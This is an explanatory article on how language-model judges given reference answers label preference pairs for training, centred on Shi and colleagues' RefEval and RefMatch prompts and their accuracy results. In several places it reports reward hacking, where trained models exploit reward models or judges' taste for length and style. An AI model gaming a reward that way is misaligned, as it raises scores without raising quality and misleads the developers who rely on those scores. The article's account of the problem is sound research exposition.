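# Language model judges that use reference answers to label preferences for model training

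## Preference labels, reward models and reference outputs

A large language model first learns to predict text from very large collections of text. Developers then train it further to answer instructions well, a stage called post-training. Much of post-training depends on preference labels, which mark one answer to an instruction as better than another. People can supply these labels, and so can a second language model prompted to act as a judge. The judge may also have a reference output, which is a high-quality answer to the same instruction by a person or a stronger model. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used judges with reference outputs to train two small open models, without building a separate scoring model from preference data.

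For example, a tenant might ask a model to write a short, polite email asking the landlord to fix the kitchen tap, which has been dripping since Monday. Answer A has three sentences that mention the tap and Monday and ask when a plumber could come. Answer B has four warm, fluent paragraphs, but it says the leak began on Sunday and ends with a lecture on tenants' rights. The reference output is a four-sentence email that gets the facts right, asks for a visit this week and offers some evening times. Most people would pick A over B. Their choice is a preference label, and the instruction together with A (preferred) and B (rejected) forms a preference pair.

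### From demonstrations to a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the usual order of the stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), adapting earlier work on summarisation. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce a given answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one). SFT on the landlord email would raise the probability of each successive token of the reference output. It would not use Answer B, so it would not mark that answer's wrong date as a fault.

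Ouyang and colleagues' contractors then produced preference labels by ranking four to nine model answers to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that ranking answers is often easier than writing them. A tenant who struggles to draft the email can still see that B is worse. But the labels are noisy, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

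A reward model turns these labels into a score for any answer. It is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it takes in an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual training method assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

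If the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every score would not change it.

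Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on contractors' preference labels. The models predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate, so a reward model could not learn much more from such labels.

In the last stage, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to raise the scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A penalty keeps the model close to its SFT version, because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

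### AI feedback and LLM judges

Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or score answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback follows the same steps as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the judge replaces the human labellers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek asked an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare two answers to each query. Judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, so they ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order and kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. They then trained a reward model for helpfulness on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

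Most judges that label preferences are reference-free, meaning they receive only the instruction and the answers. A reference-guided judge also receives a reference output and directions on how to use it. In the landlord email example, a reference-guided judge can compare B with a correct email, while a reference-free judge has to detect without one that B changed Monday to Sunday.

### Training on scores and training on pairs

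Two training methods recur in this field. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works with scores. For each instruction it samples a group of $G$ answers from the model, obtains a reward $r_i$ for each, and computes an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four versions of the email and they score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the two versions above the mean more likely and the two below it less likely. The group average replaces the critic, or value model, an extra network that older algorithms train to estimate how good an answer should be. *OR Else* (2026) lists the reduced training and storage as the benefit. The drawback is that the method learns only from differences within a group, so it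 learns nothing from four emails with identical scores, which all have an advantage of zero.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. When nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so the advantages are large. If one answer in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is about 3.9. If eight of the 16 earn a reward of 1, each of those eight has an advantage of 1.

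Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In DPO, the word "reference" has a second meaning. The method measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, usually the model as it stood when DPO began. Researchers call this copy the reference policy or reference model. It is a set of network weights that assigns probabilities to answers, and judges never consult it. They read reference outputs, which are pieces of text such as the four-sentence email. DPO needs a reference policy even when nobody has written any reference outputs.

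### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as a match with a known solution, without a person or a judge. This is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and a rule that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. The training set also had about 15,000 prompts with formal constraints that a short program can test. When the Tulu 3 team added a reward model's scores to the check, the results became noisier, and the team advises against it.

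Guo and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct final results and for a required format, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. They did not use trained reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had observed that models learn to exploit them in long training runs. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score without raising the quality that the score should measure. Checking the final result exactly gives a model far fewer ways to do this.

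Mathematics suits this approach because a problem usually has one short final answer, which a program can check however the model reached it. The landlord email has thousands of good versions. Answer A does not match the reference output word for word, so an exact check would give it zero, the same as B. A program could confirm that an email is under 80 words or contains the word "Monday", but not that it is polite or that a landlord would know what to do after reading it. Advice, explanation and most other writing are hard to check for the same reason. Guo and colleagues say that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up pure reinforcement learning on these tasks remains an open challenge.

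In 2026, researchers were still working on how to train models for tasks that have no exact check. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) replaces exact verification with learned verification, arguing that many instructions allow no single exact check. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to learn a reward that recognises expert writing, and warns that models optimised without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text.

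### How chat evaluation gave up references

Researchers used reference outputs long before chat models. They scored machine translations and summaries by their overlap with reference texts, using metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. This method works less well for open-ended chat. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain that it is hard to collect references diverse enough to cover all the valid answers to an open-ended instruction. Strong language models offered a way to avoid this problem because they could compare two answers without a reference.

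*Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, also includes an automatic test that still used a reference answer. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, first read three models' answers to a prompt and wrote its own, which it then used as the reference when comparing other models.

Shi and colleagues measure their trained models on two reference-free benchmarks. One is AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means a tie with the baseline.

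The first version of AlpacaEval was easy to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%. Long answers like the four-paragraph Answer B benefit from this. To correct for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. This estimates what the win rate would have been with answers of equal length. After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Shi and colleagues report this length-controlled win rate.

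Arena-Hard uses harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. A language model graded the prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and the team drew 500 prompts, many of them technical problems, from the topics with high grades. A judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model on a five-point scale, then does so again with the order swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. Before each verdict, the judge writes its own solution, which is similar to a reference answer but limited by the judge's own ability to solve the problem.

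| | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 805, typical of user requests | 500, selected for difficulty |
| Baseline answers | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) |
| Original judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Correction for known biases | regression removes the effect of length | each pair judged in both orders |

Both benchmarks rank models much as human voters do. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation with Chatbot Arena of 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues, using a different set of models, found 0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.92 for AlpacaEval. These correlations are for rankings of whole models and do not guarantee that the judge is right about any particular pair of emails. The baselines are also old, and although small models still have plenty of room to improve, strong models score near the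 top of the scale. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard.

A verifiable reward can improve reasoning while doing little for chat. When Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, its AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its AlpacaEval score rose by less than six points and its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. A later stage added reward models for general requests, after which scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. Some of that last gain may come from the model learning to satisfy a style of judging, since a judge prompted in Arena-Hard's format labeled the data for the helpfulness reward model. The team used the preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use risked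 reward hacking.

### A judge as a soft verifier

Rewards in mathematics are reliable because answers can be checked against a known solution. Chat training uses judges and reward models, which usually have no reference answer to work from. Shi and colleagues ask whether a judge given a good reference output can act as a "soft verifier" where no exact check exists. The judge would use the reference to determine which facts matter, how much the instruction calls for and what a successful answer looks like. It would then pick whichever of two answers comes closer to that standard, without requiring either to match the reference.

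One advantage of using reference outputs is that good answers may be available where preference labels are scarce or expensive. Shi and colleagues also let the model being trained judge its own outputs, so the references are the only outside help. That help is substantial because a much stronger model wrote the references, and Shi and colleagues describe the process as "semi-self-improvement".

The old objection to references still applies, since one email cannot represent every good email. References are worth trying again because a language model can judge meaning, which a count of shared words cannot do. For example, an email that offers Saturday morning instead of the evenings is as good as the reference, while one that changes a single word, so that the tap began to drip on Sunday, is wrong. A soft verifier is useful only to the extent that it can tell acceptable differences from errors.

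## How a judge uses a reference to choose between two answers

Shi and colleagues put the instruction, the reference output and the two answers into one prompt. The prompt labels the answers "Output (a)" and "Output (b)" and lists what the judge should look for. The judge replies with only one of these labels, so it cannot declare a tie or explain its choice. They use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same choice every time.

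They then swap the two answers and run the prompt again. In the landlord example, the three-sentence email is Output (a) and the four-paragraph one is Output (b) in the first run, and the labels are reversed in the second. If the judge picks the short email both times, its choice did not depend on the order.

### Why each pair goes through the judge twice

Many LLM judges favour whichever answer comes first, a tendency called position bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, measured it with MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn test conversations. They sampled two similar answers from GPT-3.5 to each opening question and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of the pairs.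 The test was hard because some of the paired answers were so similar that a person could not have chosen between them either.

A judge's written reasons do not reveal that the order of the answers affected its choice. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders. Each time, it said that the first answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics.

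Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of LLM judges, reports that researchers have widely adopted this swap when they produce preference labels for training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) still describes it as the most common remedy. *JudgeLM* (2023) notes that judging twice doubles the computation and leaves the judge as biased as before, and proposes fine-tuning judges on examples shown in both orders. Swapping does leave the judge biased, but it still helps with training labels because a developer can discard pairs whose verdict flips.

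Shi and colleagues use the swap to measure judge accuracy, which they average over the two orders. If $r$ is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders and $f$ is the share on which its verdict flips, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

If the judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places, it is right once and wrong once, so it earns half a point for that pair. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore scores 50%, about what random guessing would score.

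The formula also separates errors that depend on the order of the answers from errors the judge makes in both orders. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on deliberately difficult pairs. With one of the paper's prompts, GPT-4's accuracy was 82.6%, and it gave the same verdict in both orders on 88.0% of the pairs. It therefore flipped on 12.0%, was right both times on 76.6% and was wrong both times on 11.4%. Swapping the order cannot detect the errors made both times, because the two verdicts agree. A reference output might correct some of them.

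### What the RefEval and RefMatch prompts ask for

Earlier prompts included a reference with the two answers but gave the judge little guidance on how to use it. Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts with explicit directions, RefEval and RefMatch, and a reference-free prompt for comparison.

With the reference-free prompt, the judge chooses which output follows the instruction better. The prompt lists four considerations: the output should do everything the instruction requires and nothing unrelated, its facts should be correct, it should be brief unless the instruction calls for an explanation, and the order of the outputs should not affect the choice.

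RefEval keeps all four and adds the reference, which it describes as effective and factually correct. The judge has to check each output's facts, especially numbers, against the reference. It also has to work out what makes the reference helpful and natural, and compare how closely each output matches it. It should mark down content that goes beyond the reference. In the landlord example, both the wrong day and the lecture on tenants' rights would count against Answer B.

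With RefMatch, the judge decides which output is more similar to a "ground-truth" reference, rather than which is better. The judge must first identify which features of the reference are essential given the instruction, and it must ignore surface similarities in any output that fails the instruction's requirements. For instance, an output with the wrong number of items does not count as a match, however much wording it shares with the reference.

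| | Reference-free prompt | RefEval | RefMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Which output follows the instruction better? | Which output follows the instruction better? | Which output is more similar to the reference? |
| Facts | Check for errors | Check against the reference | No separate check |
| Extra content | Prefer a brief answer | Prefer a brief answer, and discourage anything beyond the reference | Discourage anything beyond the reference |

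Both reference-guided prompts tell the judge that the reference is right. RefEval's final question is still about the instruction, so the judge can rely more on its own assessment.

### An attractive answer that breaks the instruction

Zeng and colleagues built their test set, LLMBar, around answers that look good but fail to do what the user asked. In one pair, the instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. One answer is just "96". The other explains in two full sentences how to find the surface area of any cube and ends with the formula $6s^2$. The longer answer looks more helpful, but it never applies the formula to this cube, so it doesn't give the number the user asked for.

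Suppose the reference output reads "6 × 4² = 96 square units". A judge using RefEval can go through its directions in order:

1. The instruction asks for a calculation, and only the short answer gives a result.
2. The short answer's figure matches the reference. The long answer has no figure to compare. Its explanation also says to multiply the side by itself twice, which, read literally, gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, the cube's volume.
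3. The reference applies the formula to this cube, while the long answer discusses cubes in general.
4. The general explanation is extra content, which counts against it.

The short answer is better in every respect. RefMatch should lead to the same choice because the essential feature of the reference is the value 96.

A reference can also make mistakes easier to detect. The small model that wrote the short answer in this pair originally replied "144", and Zeng and colleagues corrected it by hand. Without a reference, a judge would have to do the calculation itself to detect that mistake. With the reference, it only has to compare 144 with 96.

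LLMBar has 419 such pairs. The 100 in its "natural" part come from existing preference datasets, after the team removed or rewrote pairs in which neither answer was objectively better. The other 319 are adversarial. To make many of them, the team paired a weaker model's answer to the actual instruction with a polished answer to a related but different instruction. They then tested each candidate pair with judges based on ChatGPT and discarded it if most of the verdicts were correct. Expert annotators still agreed on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs, so the right choice is usually clear to a careful reader.

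Reward models of the time did not reliably pick the better answer. One trained on human preference labels picked it in 38.0% of the adversarial pairs, well below chance. A model trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to write answers like the general lecture on cubes.

### How much a reference improves accuracy

Shi and colleagues tested their prompts on 1,385 human-labelled pairs from five datasets. Two of the datasets were the natural and adversarial parts of LLMBar. They also used 200 expert comparisons from MT-Bench and 411 pairs from InstruSum, a dataset of summaries written to detailed instructions, keeping only the InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed. The remaining 355 pairs came from *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around instructions with human-written answers.

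The judges were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the references. The researchers averaged accuracy over the five datasets with equal weight, so the 100 natural LLMBar pairs count as much as the 411 summaries.

| Prompt | Source of the reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's basic prompt | none | 72.3% |
| HREF's basic prompt | none | 72.5% |
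| Shi and colleagues' reference-free prompt | none | 73.7% |
| LLMBar's reference prompt | the judge itself | 73.3% |
| LLMBar's reference prompt | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| HREF's reference prompt | GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

RefEval scores 5.4 points higher than Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt, which has the same structure and most of the same directions. This gain is a better estimate of what a reference and directions for using it contribute than the 6.8-point gain Shi and colleagues report. The 6.8-point gain is over LLMBar's basic prompt, which differs from RefEval in more than the missing reference.

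Without such directions, a reference improves accuracy much less. Adding one raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0% with LLMBar's prompts and from 72.5% to 74.8% with HREF's. All the reference-guided prompts used references by GPT-4o, but their accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 79.1%, so the wording of the prompt accounts for about five points. The researchers also tested a version of RefEval that used LLMBar's general evaluation rules. This version described the reference as an example of a successful answer but didn't tell the judge to check facts against it, and it reached only 75.2%.

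The gain also varies by dataset. Compared with the reference-free prompt, RefEval added 7.3 points on HREF and 7.1 on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, but only about 3.5 on InstruSum and on the natural LLMBar pairs. It added 5.8 on MT-Bench, partly because the baseline there was weak. HREF's basic prompt, which also uses no reference, reached 76.5% on MT-Bench, almost as high as RefEval's 76.7%.

### Weaker judges gain the most

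The average hides large differences between the 11 judges.

| Judge | LLMBar's basic prompt | Reference-free prompt | RefEval | Gain over reference-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 | +8.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 73.2 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 71.8 | 79.4 | +7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 | +5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | +2.9 |
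| GLM-4-9B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 79.5 | +2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.3 | 80.1 | 84.9 | +4.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 | +4.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | +0.3 |

The three judges with the lowest reference-free accuracy gained between 7.6 and 9.5 points. Of the three with the highest, two gained at most 1.2 points and one, Qwen-2.5-14B, became less accurate. That loss contradicts Shi and colleagues' claim that RefEval significantly improved every model over the reference-free baselines. They also do not mark the 0.3-point gain for Llama-3.1-70B as significant. The 11 gains average 4.2 points, but the overall results give 5.4, so the typical gain is around four or five points.

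A judge model's size only roughly predicts whether it will benefit from a reference. With a reference, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model matched Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost eight times as large.

Llama-3-8B is of particular interest because Shi and colleagues later train it on its own judgments. They report that RefEval raised its accuracy by 17.4 points over LLMBar's basic prompt. Switching to a better reference-free prompt accounted for 12.2 of those points, and adding the reference and its directions accounted for the other 5.2. The model would mislabel about 28 of every 100 pairs like these with the better reference-free prompt and about 22 or 23 with RefEval.

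That estimate may not hold for training. Most of the test pairs have a fairly clear winner, because the dataset builders or Shi and colleagues removed ties and disputed cases. Training pairs are drawn from several answers by one model to the same instruction, and these can differ much less.

### Where the information comes from

A reference could help a judge by supplying knowledge that the judge lacks or by helping it use knowledge that it already has. Tests in which a judge writes its own reference can separate these effects, because that reference adds no outside knowledge.

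Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, which they called "reference-guided grading". They had noticed that GPT-4 sometimes approved wrong answers to arithmetic problems that it could solve itself. In one problem, a customer buys five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45, for a total of \$280. The two answers GPT-4 had to judge were \$115 and \$295. It listed the correct subtotals of \$100, \$90 and \$90, but added them up to \$295 and marked the second answer correct. When the researchers gave it the problem alone, it answered \$280.

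The researchers tested two ways to stop GPT-4 from accepting wrong answers, using ten mathematics questions and judging each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. Asking it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6, but the two answers were still in the prompt and it often copied their mistakes. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the answers and put its solution into the grading prompt as a reference, which reduced the failures to 3. The reference helped, even though it added no outside information, because GPT-4 had written it before seeing answers that could mislead it.

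Twenty judgments are too few for a precise estimate, and arithmetic is a favourable case because each problem has one right result. The effect is much smaller on general instructions. When Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 references it had written itself for the adversarial LLMBar pairs, its accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.6%. ChatGPT's rose from 30.6% to 31.7%, but the team had selected these pairs to mislead ChatGPT, which made them unusually hard for it. A short list of general rules, such as prioritising faithful execution of the instruction, had already raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73.1% to 80.8%, a larger gain than the references gave.

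References from a stronger model can improve a judge's accuracy far more. Zeng and colleagues also tested Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to score answers. Its accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 47.7% without references and 59.7% with references written by GPT-4.

Shi and colleagues' results for GPT-4o fit this pattern. GPT-4o scored 87.6% as a judge using RefEval and its own references, and 86.8% using the reference-free prompt. This 0.8-point gain is far below the average gain of the 11 weaker judges, which also used GPT-4o's references. Most of the weaker judges' gain therefore seems to come from GPT-4o's knowledge of what a good answer contains, which RefEval's directions helped them apply. Consistent with this, human corrections to the references improved GPT-4o's judgments a little further on hard pairs.

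With LLMBar's reference prompt, however, references from the stronger GPT-4o raised the 11 judges' average by only 0.7 points, from 73.3% with their own references to 74.0%. That prompt describes the reference only as the work of a strong AI assistant and gives no directions for using it. Better references seem to help a weak judge little without such directions. Shi and colleagues did not run the 11 judges on RefEval with self-written references, which would have shown more exactly how much of the gain comes from the stronger model's knowledge and how much from the directions.

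RefMatch lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 84.6%, 2.2 points below the reference-free prompt. A likely reason is that RefMatch replaces the judge's own assessment with similarity to one text. This helps a judge that is much weaker than the reference's author, but GPT-4o was comparing answers with a text no better than one it could write itself. For example, the user in one LLMBar pair asks for a nickname. One answer first asks for an interesting fact about the user, and the other offers the nickname "Nickname". The human label favours the first answer, but a reference that simply proposed a nickname would look more like the second.

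### References written by people

Lyu and colleagues used human-written answers as references. Four annotators, who did not see the references, labelled their preference for each of 1,752 pairs of answers across 11 task categories. Lyu and colleagues then measured how often a judge agreed with the majority of three annotators, averaged over every choice of three from the four.

Human-written references raised the judge's agreement with human annotators from 66.2% to 67.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 59.4% to 62.6% for GPT-4. Llama-3.1-70B had little room to improve, because annotators agreed with one another only 67.0% of the time. For the smallest Llama judge, agreement fell from 58.7% to 56.8%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a certain level of ability before it can use a reference properly. Shi and colleagues' results are evidence against a simple size threshold, since Mistral-7B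 was their weakest judge and still gained 8.4 points.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. References helped Lyu and colleagues' best judge, Llama-3.1-70B, most on tasks where answers are easy to check. With references, its agreement with people rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied passage, and from 66.8% to 73.8% on reasoning about tables of numbers. Its agreement fell from 58.5% to 55.3% on open questions, from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming, and from 69.0% to 64.0% on fact-checking.

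Shi and colleagues used only five of HREF's 11 categories. They left out brainstorming and open questions as too subjective, and summarisation because InstruSum already covered it. These reasons are sensible, but references had made Llama-3.1-70B a worse judge in those three categories and a better one in all five that were kept. The 7.3-point gain on HREF therefore comes from the kinds of task where a reference is most likely to help, and a developer who wants labels for brainstorming should not expect the same gain.

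Lyu and colleagues also compared human-written references with ones by GPT-4-Turbo, and the human ones produced higher agreement for every LLM judge. But when the same judges had to choose between a human answer and a model's answer, all strongly preferred the model's. The researchers think that the judges favour the style of model-written text and overlook qualities such as correctness, which a human reference brings to their attention.

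### Agreement between judges and scores for single answers

References also make different judges agree more often. Shi and colleagues found that average agreement across all pairs of the 11 judges rose from 76.6% with the reference-free prompt to 81.4% with RefEval. They suggest that a shared reference reduces the variation in subjective judgment.

Higher accuracy alone could produce a rise of this size. Two judges with accuracy $p$ and independent errors are both right or both wrong with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so their agreement rises from about 61% to about 67% as $p$ goes from 73.7% to 79.1%. Actual agreement is much higher in both cases because judges tend to be right on the same easy pairs and to make the same mistakes. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of correctness, especially when every judge uses the same reference and would repeat any error in it.

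Some training methods, including GRPO, need a score for each answer instead of a choice between two. Shi and colleagues adapted RefEval for these methods by giving the judge one answer and the reference and asking for a score from 1 to 5. The prompt contains only one answer, so there is no order to swap. To measure accuracy, they treated the answer with the higher score as the judge's choice. Accuracy for the 11 judges was 73.6% with references and 67.8% without. As with the 6.8-point figure, the judges without references used a version of LLMBar's older prompt, so the reference may account for only part of the difference. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the average rose from 80.0% to 81.7% with references.

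With references, scoring was less accurate (73.6%) than direct comparison (79.1%). One weakness of scoring is that answers often tie. When Zeng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score answers from 0 to 9, it gave both answers in a pair the same score about half the time.

Newer judges also have this problem, and averaging repeated scores reduces it. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each question from 1 to 10, without reference outputs. They counted the judge as correct only if the best answer alone received the highest score. Accuracy was 71.7% with a standard prompt and 74.7% when they added one sentence on what to look for in that type of task. Averaging eight scores per answer with the standard prompt raised accuracy to 81.5% and reduced the share of ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Doing both raised accuracy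 to 83.6%.

These figures come from a different test, so they cannot be compared directly with Shi and colleagues' results. They do show that a judge can improve by several points without outside knowledge, though this takes more computation. Shi and colleagues took a single greedy verdict for each order of the two answers, and neither study combined reference outputs with averaged scores, so it is unclear how much of each gain would remain if the two methods were used together.

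## When the reference is weak, wrong or one of many good answers

Most of the references discussed so far came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the 11 judges that used them. Developers will not always have a stronger model to write references, and even GPT-4o makes mistakes. A correct reference can also mislead a judge if the instruction has many other good answers.

### References from weaker models

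Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's references with references from two smaller models, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and Tulu-2-7B (7 billion). Two judges used these references with the RefEval prompt. The averages cover four of the five datasets, excluding HREF.

| Source of the reference | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Qwen-2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
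| Mistral-Nemo | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |

The smaller judge gained about two points even from Tulu's references. The larger judge's average across the four datasets rose from 83.2% without references to 83.4% with Tulu's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Shi and colleagues compare the 83.4% with a reference-free score of 80.3%, which makes the gain look like three points, but 80.3% is this judge's score on the adversarial LLMBar pairs alone.

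Mistral-Nemo was among the weakest of the 11 judges, yet its references raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 1.8 points. A model that is poor at choosing between two answers can apparently still write a usable one.

The Llama-3.1-70B figures need some caution. GPT-4o's references raised this judge's accuracy by 0.3 points over all five datasets, compared with 2.4 points here. Both results can be right only if the judge scored about 95% on HREF without a reference and about 87% with one. Those scores are hard to believe, because GPT-4o scored 92.8% on HREF without a reference, and HREF is where references helped the 11 judges most. The two sets of averages may come from different runs, so small differences between them mean little.

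A separate test supports the finding that weak references can help a weak judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as a judge and tested it on MT-Bench, LLMBar and AlpacaFarm, another set of human comparisons. Its average accuracy was 59.9% without references, 65.1% with references by a Llama model of the same size and 68.8% with references by GPT-4. The judge therefore gained 5.2 points without a stronger model's references. Shi and colleagues' judges gained much less from references they wrote themselves, perhaps because they weren't trained to use references.

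Weaker references can also help in training, where Shi and colleagues got a better model with GPT-4o-mini's references than with reference-free judging.

### Correcting references by hand

A person can correct a flawed reference. Shi and colleagues tried this on the adversarial LLMBar pairs. One of them, an expert in language processing, revised 23 of GPT-4o's references. The expert saw the instruction and the original reference but not the two answers or the human label, so the corrections could not favour either answer.

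| Judge, using RefEval | GPT-4o's references | With 23 corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The gains are consistent, but the choice of references limits what they show. All 23 references came from pairs that the GPT-4o judge had got wrong, so almost any change in its verdicts on those pairs would raise its score. The other three judges are a fairer test because the team did not choose the pairs based on those judges' mistakes, although judges given the same flawed reference probably share some errors.

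GPT-4o's gain of 1.6 points is about five of the 319 pairs. Correcting all 23 verdicts could have added up to 7.2 points. Most of the errors therefore remained after an expert had improved the reference, so they must have had some other cause. The experiment also cannot show the effect of rewriting all 319 references, because new references could make some correct verdicts wrong.

### References that contain errors

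A weak reference may only be clumsy or incomplete. A reference with a factual error is more dangerous, because a judge that checks answers against it will penalise the correct answer.

MT-Bench includes GPT-4's reference answers for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked all 40 and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4's reference answer drops a minus sign and gives the area as 0, with the three points on a line. The correct area is 3. A judge that grades against this reference as instructed would mark down every correct answer.

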